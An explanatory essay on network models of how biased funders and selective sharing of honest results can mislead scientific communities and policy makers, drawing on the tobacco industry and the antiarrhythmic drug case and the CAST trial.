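# Biased Funders and Selective Sharing of Results in Scientific Communities

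## The question and the basic model

Scientific communities sometimes settle on false beliefs, and the public sometimes keeps believing something false after scientists have corrected it. Fraud and incompetence explain some of these failures. Philosophers of science and economists have also studied another kind, in which every study is honest and people reason correctly from the studies they have read, but still reach a false conclusion. A company with a product to protect can deliberately cause this kind of failure.

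The reason is that real evidence is noisy. A drug that works better than its rival will still do worse in some trials by chance. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, a study of the tobacco industry's tactics, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) point out that research on difficult, probabilistic questions produces results on more than one side. A reader therefore needs a large and unbiased sample of the results to form a reliable belief. Anyone who can bias the sample can influence what the reader believes, even if every study in it is sound.

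Tobacco is the standard historical case. The same question now arises for the companies that develop the most capable AI models, because they fund, carry out and publish research on the safety of their own products.

### Where an interested party can act

An interested party can step in at three points between the laboratory and the public.

A company can influence who gets funded by giving money to scientists whose methods or topics already favour it (industrial selection). The scientists carry on with work they already believed in, but with more resources, so nobody has to change their mind.

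A company can also influence which results reach publication. It runs or pays for its own studies, which are done properly, but publishes only the ones with favorable results. Weatherall and colleagues call this biased production.

A company can also influence which published results people hear about. In selective sharing, independent scientists do the studies, which may already be in journals. The company just makes sure that doctors, journalists and legislators hear about the results that suit its interests.

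None of the three practices above is fraud, in which someone invents data, alters them, or misreports what happened. An auditor could go through the raw data of any single paper and find nothing wrong, so safeguards that check papers one at a time will tend to miss these practices. The distinction from fraud is least comfortable when unfavourable results go unpublished, which Weatherall and colleagues describe as a common practice that people do not always consider particularly unethical. They also argue that fraud is unnecessary for misleading the public, and that it is riskier and often less effective than these practices. The claim about effectiveness rests largely on simulations, so it depends on how those simulations work.

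### Two options and one update

Most of these simulations start from a network model in which scientists test options, share results along fixed links and revise their beliefs. The scientists face a two-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. In this problem, a gambler faces two machines with different payout rates and can find out which is better only by playing.

In the simplest version, everyone knows the success rate of one of the machines. For example, clinicians may have long used drug A, which they know works for half of their patients, and now have a new drug, B. B's success rate is either above or below one half by the same small margin, and nobody knows which. In the simulations B is better, and the community has to discover this.

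Each clinician has a credence that B is better: a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule tells the clinician how to revise it when evidence arrives. If H is the hypothesis that B is better and E is the new evidence, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Odds are easier to work with by hand. The new odds on H equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if H is true and divided by its probability if H is false.

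Suppose B succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time. A scientist starts with credence 0.5 that the rate is 55%, or odds of 1 to 1, and then sees B succeed in 6 patients out of 10. If the true rate is 55%, the probability of a particular sequence with six successes and four failures is 0.55⁶ × 0.45⁴. If the true rate is 45%, it is 0.45⁶ × 0.55⁴. (The number of possible sequences is the same in both cases and cancels.) The first probability divided by the second is (0.55/0.45)², or about 1.49. The odds are now about 1.49 to 1, so the credence is 1.49/2.49, or about 0.60.

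Only the surplus of successes over failures matters in this calculation. A study with 51 successes in 100 would change the scientist's belief exactly as much as one with 6 in 10, since both have a surplus of two. The table shows how other results would change the same scientist's belief, and how often each occurs when B is the better drug.

| Successes in 10 | Odds that B is better | New credence | Chance of this result if B is better |
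|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 to 1 | 0.31 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.67 to 1 | 0.40 | 16% |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 23% |
| 6 | 1.49 to 1 | 0.60 | 24% |
| 7 | 2.23 to 1 | 0.69 | 17% |

With the rarer results included, about 26% of honest ten-patient studies of the better drug have more failures than successes, so a party that wants people to believe in A has plenty of genuine results to share.

### From one scientist to a community

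The network model comes from economics. In *Learning from Neighbours*, Bala and Goyal (1998) asked how people choose between actions with unknown payoffs when they can learn from their own experience and their neighbours'. One of their applications was a group of farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop. The philosopher Kevin Zollman then treated the people in the model as scientists and the actions as rival theories or treatments. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated the model as follows.

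1. Each scientist starts with a random credence that B is better, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. Each scientist tests the option that scientist currently prefers: B if the credence is above 0.5, A if it is below.
3. Each scientist sees the outcome, along with the outcomes of all neighbours, meaning the scientists at the other end of a direct link.
4. Everyone updates on all of this by Bayes' rule.
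5. The cycle repeats until either everyone is testing A or everyone is almost certain of B (a credence above 0.9999 in Zollman's runs).

Everyone already knows how well A works, so testing it reveals nothing about B. Once the last scientist gives up on B, evidence about B stops arriving and the mistake is permanent. Bad luck at the wrong moment is enough to cause this. A community that leans towards B, by contrast, keeps producing evidence about B.

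Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, whose credences that a new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the two above 0.5 test it. The treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so the chance of getting both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. After the researchers share their results and update, their credences fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and nobody tests the treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only one of the two results, their credence would have fallen only to about 0.56, and testing would have continued.

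Each researcher in this story reported honestly and updated correctly, but sharing their results led them to abandon the better treatment. Sharing still helps on the whole. In *Modeling How False Beliefs Spread*, O'Connor and Weatherall point out that without it, scientists who start out favoring the worse treatment never see the evidence that could change their minds, and that scientists in the model tend to do better together than alone. But even with no interested party involved, communities don't always reach the truth. In Zollman's simulations of six-person communities, roughly 80% to 90% of runs did, depending on who was linked to whom.

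### The Zollman effect

Zollman compared three arrangements in detail. In a cycle, the scientists form a ring and each has two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle with one scientist at the hub who is linked to everyone. In a complete network, everyone is linked to everyone else. In 10,000 runs at each network size, scientists reached the truth most often in the cycle, less often in the wheel and least often in the complete network. They were fastest in the complete network, followed by the wheel and then the cycle.

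Bala and Goyal (1996) had already described an extreme case of this in *Learning from Neighbors*, the working-paper version of their article. They imagined an infinite line of people who each see their two immediate neighbours and a "Royal Family" of five whom everyone watches. With the numbers used above, B succeeds 55% of the time, everyone starts with a credence between 0.5 and just under 0.6, and each person tries B once. The chance that all five royals fail is about 2%. If they do, everyone sees at least five failures and at most three successes, which is enough to push any of these credences below 0.5. The whole population then drops B in the second round and never returns to it. Without the Royal Family, the population is certain to end up with the better option.

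Zollman's results suggest that the royals' prominence does not explain the failures, since the complete network has no hub and does even worse. Zollman also simulated every possible network of three to six scientists. Among the six-person networks, density (the share of possible links that exist) predicted failure better than any other common measure of network shape, and inequality in the number of links did not correlate with success. Scientists in dense networks switch options more readily. After disappointing results for B, about four times as many scientists switched in a complete six-person network as in the most reliable one. When only one scientist was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. In a sparse network, unlucky results take longer to spread, so a few scientists who have not heard of them keep testing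 B.

In some network models, fewer links make a community slower but more often right, which is called the Zollman effect. Zollman found the same pattern in a 2010 version of the model, in which scientists can consider any success rate for an option rather than only two. In that version, strong initial opinions could have the same benefit as sparse links, because they also keep a community from abandoning an option early.

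Zollman at first believed that the ranking of the three networks held for any setting of the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations over a much wider range of settings and found that the ranking mostly does not appear (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Zollman's original runs had used a very hard problem, in which B succeeds 50.1% of the time and A 50%. At those rates, a study of 1,000 trials of B will show a success rate below one half about 46% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues kept the 1,000 trials, used ten scientists and widened the gap. The cycle's advantage over the complete network was under two percentage points when B's success rate was 51%, and zero from 52.5% upwards.

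The effect also shrinks with more scientists or larger studies. With 100 scientists and the original tiny gap, the complete network got the right answer in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds, while the cycle got it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds. It is hard to think of a field that would accept such a delay for so small a gain in accuracy. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse, so sparse links did not make these communities less accurate, but outside hard problems they only slowed the communities down. Sharing less data is also an odd remedy when data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that scientists who stubbornly keep investigating both options would protect a community with fewer drawbacks.

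Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now accepts that a range of opinions helps a community with difficult problems but matters little with easy ones. This limit restricts the study of interested parties less than it might seem to, because the disputes where a company can hope to make the evidence unclear mostly involve small effects, small studies, or both.

### What the model leaves out

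The scientists in the model are much simpler than real ones. They always test whichever option currently looks best, and they draw conclusions only from results, not from what their neighbours choose to test. Bala and Goyal made both simplifications to keep the mathematics manageable. *Ignorance in Social Networks*, a later simulation study, defends this kind of idealization by comparing it to the physicist's frictionless plane. If perfectly rational agents stay ignorant for a long time, at least some ignorance must have a cause other than bad reasoning.

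That is a fair defence of the model as a way of finding causes, but it doesn't show that the causes operate in any actual field. Rosenstock and colleagues say these models match real communities loosely at best. They treat the results as "how-potentially" stories, which show what might happen and so where to look. Such a story deserves more weight when the result holds under different settings, or when there is separate evidence that its conditions are met. Weatherall and colleagues think the tobacco industry's history provides such evidence for their model.

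Two further assumptions matter more than the rest. The first is that the scientists are disinterested, meaning that nobody with a stake in the answer decides who does the research, how they do it or how much of it they can afford. The second is that scientists share every result with their neighbours, whichever option it favours. The models of interested parties drop one of these assumptions, and advice drawn from the basic model can then be wrong. For example, Weatherall and colleagues note that sparse networks lose their advantage when an industry is trying to sway the scientists' consensus.

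## Models of funders who choose among honest scientists

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) asks whether a company could mislead a field of honest scientists just by choosing which of them to fund. Holman and Bruner took the question from an episode in cardiology and built a simulation based on it.

### The antiarrhythmic drugs

By the late 1970s cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely than others to die suddenly, and they had drugs that could suppress the extra beats. Bernard Lown, a Harvard cardiologist, proposed that suppressing them might prevent the deaths. But he warned that the drugs could worsen an arrhythmia, or irregular heartbeat, and threaten the patient's life, and he thought that most patients with arrhythmias needed no treatment. The Harvard group graded patients by risk, treated only those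 at high risk, and judged a drug by whether patients survived.

Two other cardiologists, Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, were more hopeful and judged a drug instead by whether it suppressed the arrhythmia. Suppression was a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. A trial could show suppression within days or weeks, while a survival trial would take years and cost far more.

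A lot of money depended on which view won. Holman's (2015) dissertation, *The Fundamental Antagonism*, reports that treating only Lown's severe cases would have excluded nearly 85% of the manufacturers' intended patients. The companies chose researchers like Morganroth and Winkle as partners. They also convened a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring cardiac deaths was "unreasonably expensive", and another that Lown's grading system did not suit research. Suppression slowly became the default measure, even among researchers without industry money.

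Winkle changed course after a patient on the drug encainide developed a rapid heartbeat that did not respond to the usual interventions. He reviewed 140 other patients who had taken the drug and found ten more serious incidents, some of them fatal. Three journals rejected the resulting paper before a fourth, whose editor he knew, accepted it. Winkle also began testing the drugs much more rigorously, and the companies cancelled their contracts with him. According to Holman, no company ever hired him for research again. Morganroth, meanwhile, had grants from at least a dozen manufacturers with an interest in the suppression theory. Researchers in that position published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels.

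Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after working with industry. The companies had picked him for views he already held, so they did not need to change his mind.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tested the theory directly in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). The investigators recruited heart attack survivors with few or no symptoms, gave them a drug, and kept those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months, during which 56 of 730 patients on encainide or a similar drug, flecainide, died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The drugs suppressed extra beats, as Morganroth's measure required, but raised the death rate about two and a half times.

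Earlier research had missed this danger. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a review of the interim results, notes that the companies' databases covered more than 3,000 patients and gave no sign of it. This may be partly because of how experts had classified deaths. Holman writes that industry-funded reviewers essentially blamed the drug only when they saw no other cause. Patients with bad hearts nearly always have another possible cause of death, so a study without a placebo group will tend to make the drug look safe.

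Researchers disagree about how many people the drugs killed outside the trial, though the argument about funding does not depend on the total. Holman and Bruner repeat an estimate of tens or even hundreds of thousands of deaths from Thomas Moore's book *Deadly Medicine*. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, found no sign of these deaths in national statistics. US death rates from coronary disease fell in a straight line from 1982 to 1991, with no bump when sales of the new drugs peaked and no dip when sales collapsed after the trial. This is good evidence against a large extra toll from the two new drugs. It is weaker evidence about older drugs of the same class, because doctors had prescribed those all along and a steady toll would leave no bump.

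It does depend on whether selection was the main cause, and the history is more complicated than Holman and Bruner's short account. Holman's dissertation describes several other tactics. The manufacturer 3M published the same dosing trial six times under different lead authors. Companies paid doctors to take part in trials that had no control group and served mainly to get the doctors used to prescribing the drugs. Some early trials that pointed to sudden deaths went unpublished. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, treats the whole campaign as "manufactured certainty", in which companies made a contested theory look settled. Leefmann also relays a later account by Holman in which Morganroth used the position of chair to prevent critical discussion at the conference. Holman concedes that it is often hard to tell whether money led an expert to side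 with a company or the company paid the expert for a view they already held.

So the case shows that companies selected among scientists, but it can't show that selection alone would have been enough. Testing that requires a setting where money can't change anyone's mind, which a simulation can provide.

### A funder who can see every scientist's method

Holman and Bruner started from Zollman's 2010 version of the network model and kept its cycle of testing, sharing and updating. In their version the drug is the worse option, since patients do well 50% of the time without it and 45% with it. They added four features.

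1. Some of the 20 scientists are more productive than others, with outputs spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials per round.
2. Each scientist has a methodological bias. The simulation draws a personal success rate for each option from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true rate. One scientist's honest trials might show the drug working 52% of the time, because of what that scientist counts as a success. Colleagues take these results at face value.
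3. In each round there is a 2% chance that one scientist leaves. The replacement arrives with random beliefs and a random output, but copies the methods of an existing scientist. Someone who runs twice as many trials is twice as likely to be the one copied.
4. The company funds every scientist whose personal success rate for the drug is above the true rate by more than a threshold, T. Funding adds F trials per round to that scientist's output.

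In the main simulations, T was 0.03, so the company funded anyone whose method showed the drug working more than 48% of the time. Holman and Bruner compared no funding (F = 0) with funding for 20 or 100 extra trials.

Under these rules, money does not affect what a scientist believes or how that scientist works. Scientists test only the option they favour, so a funded scientist who currently prefers no treatment will spend the company's money on studying no treatment, whereas a real company would pay for trials of its own drug.

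Even without funding, communities became less likely to settle on the better option as the spread of methods grew. At moderate spreads, many runs ended with everyone choosing the drug. Some scientists' methods ranked the drug first, and their colleagues could not correct for this. Even small amounts of funding made the problem worse, and larger amounts worsened it further. When all the scientists used the same method, funding had no effect because the company had no method to favor over the others. The pattern held in both dense and sparse networks.

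A rough calculation helps show where the damage comes from. These numbers are illustrative, not Holman and Bruner's results. Suppose the personal success rates for the drug have a standard deviation of 0.05, and F is 100. About 27% of scientists then have methods that put the drug above 48%, and the company funds them. On average, a funded scientist runs 175 trials per round and an unfunded one runs 75, so the funded scientists produce about 47% of all trials. The drug works about 51% of the time in funded scientists' trials and about 43% in the others'. If both groups are equally likely to be testing the drug, its success rate in the pooled data rises only from 45% to about 47%. Someone who read the whole literature would still correctly conclude that patients do better without the drug.

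The rest of the damage must come from newcomers inheriting methods from funded scientists. A newcomer has a 47% chance of copying a funded scientist, although only 27% of scientists have funding. The company then funds the newcomer too, because the newcomer uses the same methods. The table continues the calculation. One "turnover" means that the community has replaced all its members once.

| Turnovers | Scientists with funding | Their share of trials | Drug's success rate in the pooled data |
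|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 47% | 46.6% |
| 1 | 47% | 67% | 48.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% | 49.6% |
| 3 | 83% | 92% | 50.4% |

On these averages, the drug does not overtake the option of no treatment until the third turnover. With a 2% chance of a departure per round, one turnover of 20 scientists takes about 1,000 rounds. A small community could come to favor the drug much sooner if by chance it started with several enthusiasts, but the averages suggest that the size of the effect depends a lot on how long the simulation runs. Holman and Bruner's article does not give the number of rounds.

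Suppression went from one approach among several to the default in less than ten years, which is too fast for retirement and training alone to explain. Established cardiologists must have adopted the method too, from conferences, journals and the FDA's requirements. This cannot happen in the model, where scientists keep the same methods for their whole careers, so the model probably understates how quickly selective funding can change a field.

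### Why public money can make things worse

One possible remedy is to add a funder with no stake in the answer. Holman and Bruner tested two policies for such a funder, a public agency. Under the merit-based policy, the agency funded every scientist who produced more than 75 trials per round, counting trials that the company had paid for. This made the community less reliable. Under the selective policy, the agency used the same cut-off but did not count the company's trials, and the community became considerably more reliable.

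This happens because industry money helps a scientist qualify for public money. Scientists' outputs are spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials, so half of them pass the cut-off of 75 unaided. In these simulations the company added 20 trials, so the scientists it funded needed only 55 of their own to pass, and 90% of scientists have that many. The merit-based agency therefore funds 90% of the company's scientists and 50% of the others, which adds to the company's advantage even though the agency is impartial.

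To put numbers on this, suppose that a public grant pays for 100 extra trials per round (again an illustration).

| Public policy | Average trials, company-backed scientist | Average trials, other scientist | Company-backed scientist's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public funding | 95 | 75 | 27% |
| Merit-based | 185 | 125 | 48% |
| Selective | 145 | 125 | 16% |

The selective policy gives both groups the same amount on average, so the company's 20 extra trials still help but make up a smaller share of the total.

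Something like the merit-based policy operated in the drug case, where many of the industry-funded researchers also held NIH grants. Holman and Bruner admit that scientists might object to a funding agency that ignored part of their work. In practice, the agency would also have to know which work the company had paid for. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, point out that the simulation assumes the agency has this information. A real agency would have to rely on researchers' financial disclosures, which are often seriously flawed.

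Perfect disclosure would not solve the whole problem either. By the mid-1980s, some researchers without industry funding were also judging the drugs by how well they suppressed arrhythmias. An agency that ignored company-paid trials would have counted these researchers as independent and funded more research that used the same method.

An agency that ignored output when awarding grants would not need disclosure of who had paid for what. If it gave the same grant to a random half of all scientists, the averages would match the last row of the table. This follows from the assumption that a scientist's own output is unrelated to that scientist's bias. Holman and Bruner did not simulate a random funder, but Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto did, in a different model.

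### A funder who learns by trial and error

In the earlier model, the company can see each scientist's personal success rate from the start. In reality, not even the scientists know these rates, and past results give only a rough estimate. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's main objection is to this assumption, which they suspected of producing the effect, since a company that knows in advance who will produce helpful results can hardly fail.

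The antiarrhythmic case suggests that the objection is only partly right. The companies could read Morganroth's and Winkle's papers, see that both judged drugs by whether they suppressed arrhythmias, and expect favourable results from a drug that did, without knowing anyone's exact success rate. Methods are often public even when their biases are unknown. Winkle's later career fits the objection better, because the companies dropped him only after his findings became unfavourable to them.

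In the 2023 model, the company learns only from results. In each of 400 cycles, it decides whether to fund each of 100 scientists. Only funded scientists do studies, and each reports for or against a hypothesis that is true but bad for the company. Each scientist's chance of reporting in favour of the truth is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55, so the average scientist is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Every scientist sees all the results, adds them to a running tally, and believes whichever side is ahead. No scientists leave or join, so inheritance plays no part.

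The company keeps a score for each scientist. A helpful report makes the company more likely to fund that scientist again, and an unhelpful one makes it less likely. It learns nothing about scientists it hasn't funded. Half the time it ignores the scores and chooses at random, because otherwise it would commit too early to whoever happened to produce helpful reports in the first few cycles.

This company succeeded, although Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto had not expected it to. As the only funder, it could prevent the community from agreeing on the truth, and when methods were diverse enough, it could lead the community to agree on the false hypothesis. When they added a second funder that chose scientists at random, the company needed more diverse methods to get the same result. The community still took longer to agree on the truth than with the random funder alone, and in some runs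 it never did.

To illustrate both results, suppose the company has already learned which scientists are more likely to report against the truth than for it, and that when it chooses at random, it tosses a coin to decide whether to fund.

With a standard deviation of 0.05, only about 16 of the 100 scientists lean the company's way, most of them only slightly. In each cycle the company pays for about 25 studies chosen by coin toss and about 8 chosen deliberately. Around 53% of the reports favour the truth, so the company's funding leads the community to the truth. With a standard deviation of 0.2, about 40 scientists lean the company's way, some of them strongly. The company now chooses about 20 studies deliberately, and the share of reports favouring the truth falls to about 46%, which convinces everyone of the false hypothesis over 400 cycles. If a public funder then pays for 50 more studies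 per cycle by scientists picked at random, the share rises to about 51%, and the community narrowly reaches the truth.

### How far to trust the result on random funding

Random funding worked in this model because the average scientist was more often right than wrong, so a random sample of scientists tended to favour the truth. In a field where most researchers already use a method that favours the company, a random sample would favour the company too. Random funding of cardiologists in 1980 might have helped Lown's approach survive, but by 1986 it would have paid for many more studies of suppression.

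Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest that random allocation might be much better than merit-based funding, but their model has no merit-based funder. Their case against merit comes from Holman and Bruner's simulations, which have different rules. The table above gives some reason to think that random allocation would also do better if both were compared in a single model. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto recommend further modelling, including of the drawbacks of random funding, before anyone commits to it. They also note that most actual proposals for funding lotteries first screen applications for quality. If the screening rewards a long list of publications, it could recreate the problem with merit-based funding.

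Both funders in the model also have unlimited budgets and can fund all 100 scientists at once. A company with limited money would have to choose between trying out new scientists and paying ones who had already proved useful, so it would learn more slowly. Because neither budget is limited, the simulations do not show how much public money it would take to offset a given amount of company money.

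The company's way of learning is odd as well. Leaving out a term for expected future payoffs, the rule for updating a scientist's score is

new score = old score + α × (latest payoff − old score),

where α is the learning rate and normally lies between 0 and 1. With α at 0.1, the score moves a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff, so it reflects many past studies. With α at 1, the latest payoff replaces everything before it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto set α to 1.05, which makes the score overshoot. A scientist with a score of 1 who then earns a payoff of 0 drops to −0.05. This company hardly estimates anyone's success rate. It mostly reacts to each scientist's last result.

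They report that changing α seemed to affect only how long the model took to settle, and they leave a fuller check to later work. The setting probably doesn't exaggerate the company's power, because a company with a longer memory would be better at telling a scientist whose methods favour it from one who had a single lucky result. Still, the exact level of diversity at which the company wins is best treated as a product of the model's settings.

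### Diversity, integrity and later models

In both models the company depends on scientists using different methods. This raises a difficulty for a common view in the philosophy of science, defended by Helen Longino and others, that a variety of approaches helps a community notice its hidden biases. A newer model shows that variety can have a drawback even without a company. Michelini, Oso and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Misinterpreted Evidence on Scientific Inquiry*, simulated scientists who sometimes rely on flawed evidence and ignore sound evidence. When the distortion was severe, scientists were more likely to settle on a wrong theory if they spent a period exploring rival theories in parallel.

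These results don't imply that everyone should use the same method. Holman and Bruner's model centres the methods on the true success rates, so a community with no diversity is bound to have an accurate method. Real fields have no such guarantee. If every cardiologist had judged the drugs by arrhythmia suppression, companies could not have selected among them by method and would not have needed to. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto likewise argue only that commercial interests can exploit diversity, not that diversity is bad.

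The two models share much of their design, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent results would be. *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, a later simulation study, uses a different framework, in which scientists exchange arguments across a network. In one version, industry steers research towards experiments that are unlikely to reveal much. This tactic differs somewhat from picking scientists by their methods, but it also works by changing which research gets done, and it requires no false data. The study concludes that industry influence remains a plausible threat even under very optimistic assumptions about everything else.

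There is less support for specific remedies. Assaad, in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (2025), compared simulations using three common ways of modelling communication and found that the results depended heavily on which one they used. Assaad warns against drawing general recommendations from individual models. The case for random funding rests on one model, in which every scientist sees every result.

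The models do give strong reason to think that rules about personal integrity are not enough. Holman and Bruner discuss 2014 guidance by Heather Douglas and colleagues for researchers who accept industry money, which recommends freedom to publish, protection for whistle-blowers, varied sources of funding and independent oversight. Holman and Bruner do not object to these measures, but argue that a field could follow all of them perfectly and still be misled by selection. In the drug case there was no misconduct for a whistle-blower to report, dissenters attended the conferences, and the FDA oversaw the process.

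Korf and O'Connor (2024) extend this argument in *Networks and Values* to challenge the influential view that a funder's interests are legitimate in the "external" parts of science, such as deciding what to fund, provided that they stay out of the "internal" parts, such as weighing the evidence. Korf and O'Connor argue that funding changes which results scientists see, and so what they believe when they weigh the next result. With antiarrhythmic drugs, for example, companies began by choosing which cardiologists to pay, and a few years later the FDA was approving drugs by those cardiologists' measure of success.

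## Models of parties who pass on only favourable results

A company that chooses which scientists to fund changes what scientists believe. A company can also influence the people who rely on scientists without changing what the scientists believe. Doctors, journalists and legislators rarely read a whole literature, so they may settle on a false belief while the scientists settle on the true one. Weatherall and colleagues built a simulation to find out when this can happen, using the tobacco industry's research committee as their real-life example.

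### Scientists, policy makers and a propagandist

The scientists behave as in the basic network model, and option B is again slightly better than option A. Weatherall and colleagues then add two kinds of agent.

Policy makers have credences but do no research. Each one listens to a fixed number of scientists and updates on their results. They start sceptical, with credences in B between 0 and 0.5, and they have no influence on anyone.

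The propagandist sees every scientist's results and can reach every policy maker. It aims to make the policy makers prefer A. Under selective sharing, it never contacts the scientists, and in each round it passes on to the policy makers only the studies in which B failed more often than it succeeded.

A run ends when every scientist has a credence above 0.99 in B, or when all of them have given up on B. The results below come from the runs in which the scientists got the right answer. These made up at least 90% of runs at every setting.

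When there was no propagandist, the policy makers lagged slightly behind the scientists but ended up with accurate beliefs. A propagandist often made them nearly certain that the worse option was better, even though every result they had received was genuine and no scientist had done anything wrong.

### The tug of war over policy makers

Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war between science and industry. We can work out by hand which side wins by using log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds that B is better). Log-odds of 0 mean a credence of 0.5, and positive values favour B. They are convenient because a given result always changes them by the same amount, whatever the reader believed before.

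In an example with 20 scientists, each tests B on 10 patients per round. B's success rate is 55%, and the rival hypothesis puts it at 45%. Each success beyond the number of failures adds ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, to the log-odds in favour of the 55% rate. The average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so each scientist whom a policy maker consults adds about 0.2 per round.

About 26% of these studies have more failures than successes, which gives the propagandist about five to pass on in each round. The average misleading study has 3.5 successes and 6.5 failures, so it subtracts about 0.6. Together they subtract about 3.2. If K is the number of scientists and k the number a policy maker consults, the average change per round is

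change in log-odds ≈ 0.20k − 0.16K.

With K at 20, a policy maker must consult about 16 scientists to move towards the truth. The credence of one who starts at 0.25 and consults 10 will typically fall to about 0.001 after five rounds. Without the propagandist, it would rise above 0.999.

The next table repeats the calculation for other settings, always with 20 scientists testing B.

| B's success rate | Patients per study | Misleading studies | Scientists a policy maker must consult |
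|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 | 41% | more than 20 |
| 55% | 10 | 26% | 16 |
| 55% | 20 | 25% | 10 |
| 55% | 50 | 20% | 4 |
| 55% | 100 | 13% | 2 |
| 60% | 10 | 17% | 5 |
| 70% | 10 | 5% | 1 |

Weatherall and colleagues found the same trends in their simulations. Policy makers did better when they consulted more scientists, when studies were larger and when the true difference between the options was larger. Medicine is a good field for a propagandist because human bodies vary so much that studies often disagree.

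Study size affects how much the scientists contribute far more than it affects the propagandist. As studies grow, misleading results become rarer but each one is more convincing, and the two changes nearly cancel. The propagandist subtracts about 3.2 per round when studies have 10 patients and about 3.3 when they have 100. Each scientist consulted adds 0.2 when studies have 10 patients and 2.0 when they have 100.

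Adding scientists does not help in general, because a policy maker has limited time and may still consult only 10 people as the field grows, while the propagandist can search all of it. By the formula, someone who consults 10 scientists gains 0.4 per round if those 10 are the whole field, but loses 1.2 per round in a field of 20 and about 6 in a field of 50.

One objection is that these policy makers count some evidence twice. If a scientist they consult gets an unlucky result, they hear about it from both the scientist and the propagandist, and update each time. Weatherall and colleagues defend this as a realistic effect of repetition, but they also reran the simulations without the double counting. The results were similar in kind, though the propagandist was weaker, especially against policy makers who consulted many scientists. In the hand calculation, the number of scientists a policy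 maker needs to consult falls from 16 of 20 to 9 if the propagandist's studies count only when they are new to the policy maker. Double counting therefore accounts for a good deal of the propagandist's strength at these settings, but a policy maker who consults a handful of scientists still ends up with the wrong belief.

### When a slow consensus harms the public

The Zollman effect gives scientists a reason to settle questions slowly. While they do so, however, the propagandist keeps receiving new material.

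Suppose again that all 20 scientists are testing B and each starts at a credence of 0.5. They need log-odds of about 4.6 to reach 0.99. In a complete network, each scientist sees 20 results per round and reaches 0.99 in about two rounds. In a cycle, each sees three results per round, their own and two neighbours', and needs about eight rounds. Real runs take longer because many scientists start by testing A. The table shows the typical credence of a policy maker who starts at 0.25, at the point when the scientists agree.

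| Scientists consulted | After 2 rounds (complete network) | After 8 rounds (cycle) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

A slow consensus among the scientists gives the policy maker time to learn if the scientists are winning, but makes the policy maker's belief worse if the propagandist is winning. The simulations had the same pattern. Policy makers did better with the scientists in a cycle when the success rate was 70% and each study had 20 patients, but better with a complete network when the rate was 55% and each study had 5 patients. This complicates applying the Zollman effect, because sparse links help scientists mainly on hard problems with small studies, where the propagandist also tends to win.

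The result depends on the rule that a run of the model stops once the scientists agree. A real company has no reason to stop then, and may have plenty of old studies to keep circulating. Weatherall and colleagues note that if testing and publicity continued, policy makers would eventually become certain of one option or the other, depending only on whether the testing or the publicity influenced them more. A quick consensus protects the public only if something changes when scientists reach it, for example if they stop running small studies or governments act.

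### Companies that run their own studies

Weatherall and colleagues model biased production with a propagandist who runs its own tests of B, using the same methods as everyone else, but publishes only the studies unfavourable to B.

In this case, independent scientists no longer supply the propagandist with results to pass on, so adding scientists always helps policy makers. A propagandist with more money does more damage.

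How the party divides its money also matters. Suppose it can afford to treat 50 patients per round, and B's success rate is 55%. The table gives the average outcome for different ways of dividing up the patients.

| Studies | Studies published | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 study of 50 patients | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 studies of 10 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| 10 studies of 5 | 4.1 | −1.4 |
| 25 studies of 2 | 5.1 | −2.0 |
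| 50 studies of 1 | 22.5 | −4.5 |

A propagandist who runs 50 studies of one patient each can publish every failure and hide every success, whereas the successes and failures in a single large study appear together or not at all. Ten independent scientists with 10 patients each would add about 2.0 per round for a policy maker who consults them all. A propagandist with half their resources could therefore cancel them out with two-patient studies and outweigh them with one-patient studies, but would lose with anything larger. In the simulations, too, the smallest possible studies were always best for the propagandist.

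Publishing a stream of one-patient trials would attract attention, so in practice a propagandist does best to run the smallest studies that readers will accept. Setting a minimum trial size limits the damage, but a company that is free to publish only one in five of its studies will still leave a misleading record.

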